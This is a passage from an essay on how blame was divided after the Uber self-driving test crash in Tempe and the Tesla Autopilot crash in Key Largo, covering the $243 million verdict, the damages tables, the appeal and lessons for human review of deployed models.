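In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone helps explain why this outcome troubles some people. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the moral and legal damage, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, who had misunderstood the reactor's state partly because a control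 panel light misled them about a stuck valve.

The Tempe operator had more control than this. She could brake or steer at any moment, had an unobstructed view of the road, and had completed three weeks of training. She therefore had power and at least much of the information she needed, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. She wasn't paying attention, largely because she chose to watch a show against a clear rule. Calling her only a scapegoat would ignore that choice.

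She was responsible for her distraction, but Uber had given her a job that the NTSB noted research consistently finds people do badly. Even without her phone, she might have stopped paying close attention after dozens of uneventful trips. Uber was also responsible for making one person's attention so critical, because it had removed other safeguards, including the second operator and Volvo's braking system, and designed its own software to rely on her in an emergency.

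The idea therefore fits the consequences in Tempe better than it fits the operator's conduct. She was at fault, but she alone received a criminal penalty. Prosecutors can defend this result because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of a specific offence, and it is easier to prove that a driver was watching a screen than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime. Uber also lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its operation there. But nobody publicly answered for the decision to use one operator, which the company described simply as operational.

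### Tesla's driver and two bystanders

The second crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that his car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

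Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, Tesla had successfully blamed the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury found that the company wasn't at fault. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victims this time were third parties. They had never bought the car, seen its warnings or chosen to rely on Autopilot, so Tesla couldn't accuse them of misusing it. Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims about the design go to a jury.

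The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made inattention more likely and then failed to guard against it. Their lawyer, quoted by DW, said that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. He added that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told the world that Autopilot drove better than people. According to Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025), the families also argued that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

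Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. In a statement reproduced by Cases of Note (2025), it said he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, while he rummaged for his phone. Tesla also denied that the car was defective. According to Exlitem, Tesla argued that Autopilot only assists drivers and that the company warns every owner to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel.

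Tesla's strongest defence is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, so he was giving the car a command as well as failing to watch it. But a safer design might still have kept him from looking away or warned him in time. Automation bias is predictable, so a company can expect some customers to stop watching. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

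Uber's test software wouldn't start outside routes that the company had mapped in advance, so an operator couldn't use it on an unsuitable road by mistake. Tesla relied more on its customers' judgement, although it had less control over them. Uber could train its operators, watch video of them and dismiss them, but Tesla couldn't supervise McGee as an employer would, and warnings are a weak check on a driver who is looking at the floor.

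### How 33 per cent became $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jurors blamed Tesla's technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

These percentages express the jury's judgement of relative fault. They don't measure how much each party caused the crash, because two failures can each be enough to explain the same death. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the collision, and Volvo's braking system might have too. A jury would still have had to divide responsibility into shares adding up to 100 per cent.

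The Florida jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and the court divided these compensatory damages according to fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage similar conduct. These applied only to Tesla, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part | McGee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
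| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total compensation | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |
| Punitive damages | $200.0 million | $200.0 million | None |
| Total | $329.0 million | $242.6 million | $86.4 million |

McGee won't pay the $86.4 million, and the judgment doesn't make Tesla cover it. He wasn't a defendant in the trial, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), and CBT News reports that he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under a different rule, joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to try to recover McGee's share from him.

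The jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault, and each additional percentage point would have added $1.29 million to the compensation it owed. The punitive award had a much larger effect, raising Tesla's bill to nearly twice the plaintiffs' total losses, even though the jury considered McGee twice as responsible for the crash.

For this reason, much of the later dispute concerns punitive damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that it should owe none. Alternatively, it argued that Florida law capped them at three times the compensation awarded against it, and that the US Constitution capped them at the amount of that compensation.

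| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's part of the compensation | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's part of the compensation | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |

The two sides had also agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagreed about which figure to multiply. Tesla wanted to use only its own share of the compensation. The plaintiffs wanted to use the full $129 million, which would set the limit at $387 million and leave the jury's award intact.

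### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had turned down an offer before the trial to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the verdict ordered it to pay.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported the appeal. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes their argument that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The concern is reasonable because almost any crash looks preventable once someone has proposed an extra safeguard. But if industry practice set the limit of a company's duty, manufacturers could avoid liability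 for a common danger by all ignoring it.

The plaintiffs told the court in September that jurors had heard enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that the prospect of punitive damages encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). On 9 November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the crash on McGee's recklessness. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It could uphold the award, reduce it, order a new trial or clear Tesla, so the 33 per cent isn't yet a reliable guide to how courts will treat similar companies.

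### A driver's seconds and a reviewer's days

The Tempe operator would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching. Someone reviewing a new fraud model may have several days to repeat a test, question the developers or ask a colleague. That reviewer has less excuse for missing an obvious fault than a driver who glances away at the wrong moment, but has more excuse if the employer allows only a few minutes for each model.

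A car keeps moving when its driver fails to act, but a pipeline can keep a new model out of service until someone approves it. An inattentive reviewer then delays the release, unless they approve the model without reading the results. Once the model is in use, the reviewer's position is closer to the driver's, because any harm it causes continues until someone notices and intervenes.

Fault is often harder to divide when a model causes the harm. The Tempe investigators knew when the operator looked down, what the software had detected and how fast the car was going. An approval log usually shows who approved a decision, but not whether they read anything first. Crash victims are also easy to identify, whereas a customer whose account a model wrongly suspended may never learn that a person was supposed to check the decision.

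Neither crash shows how often human supervision works, because investigators study a trip in detail when someone dies, while an operator who brakes in time may leave only a brief log entry. Uber asked its operators to record each time they took over from the software. A company could compare such records with the hazards its operators missed to estimate how reliable the operators were, and decide before anyone was hurt whether it needed a second person.
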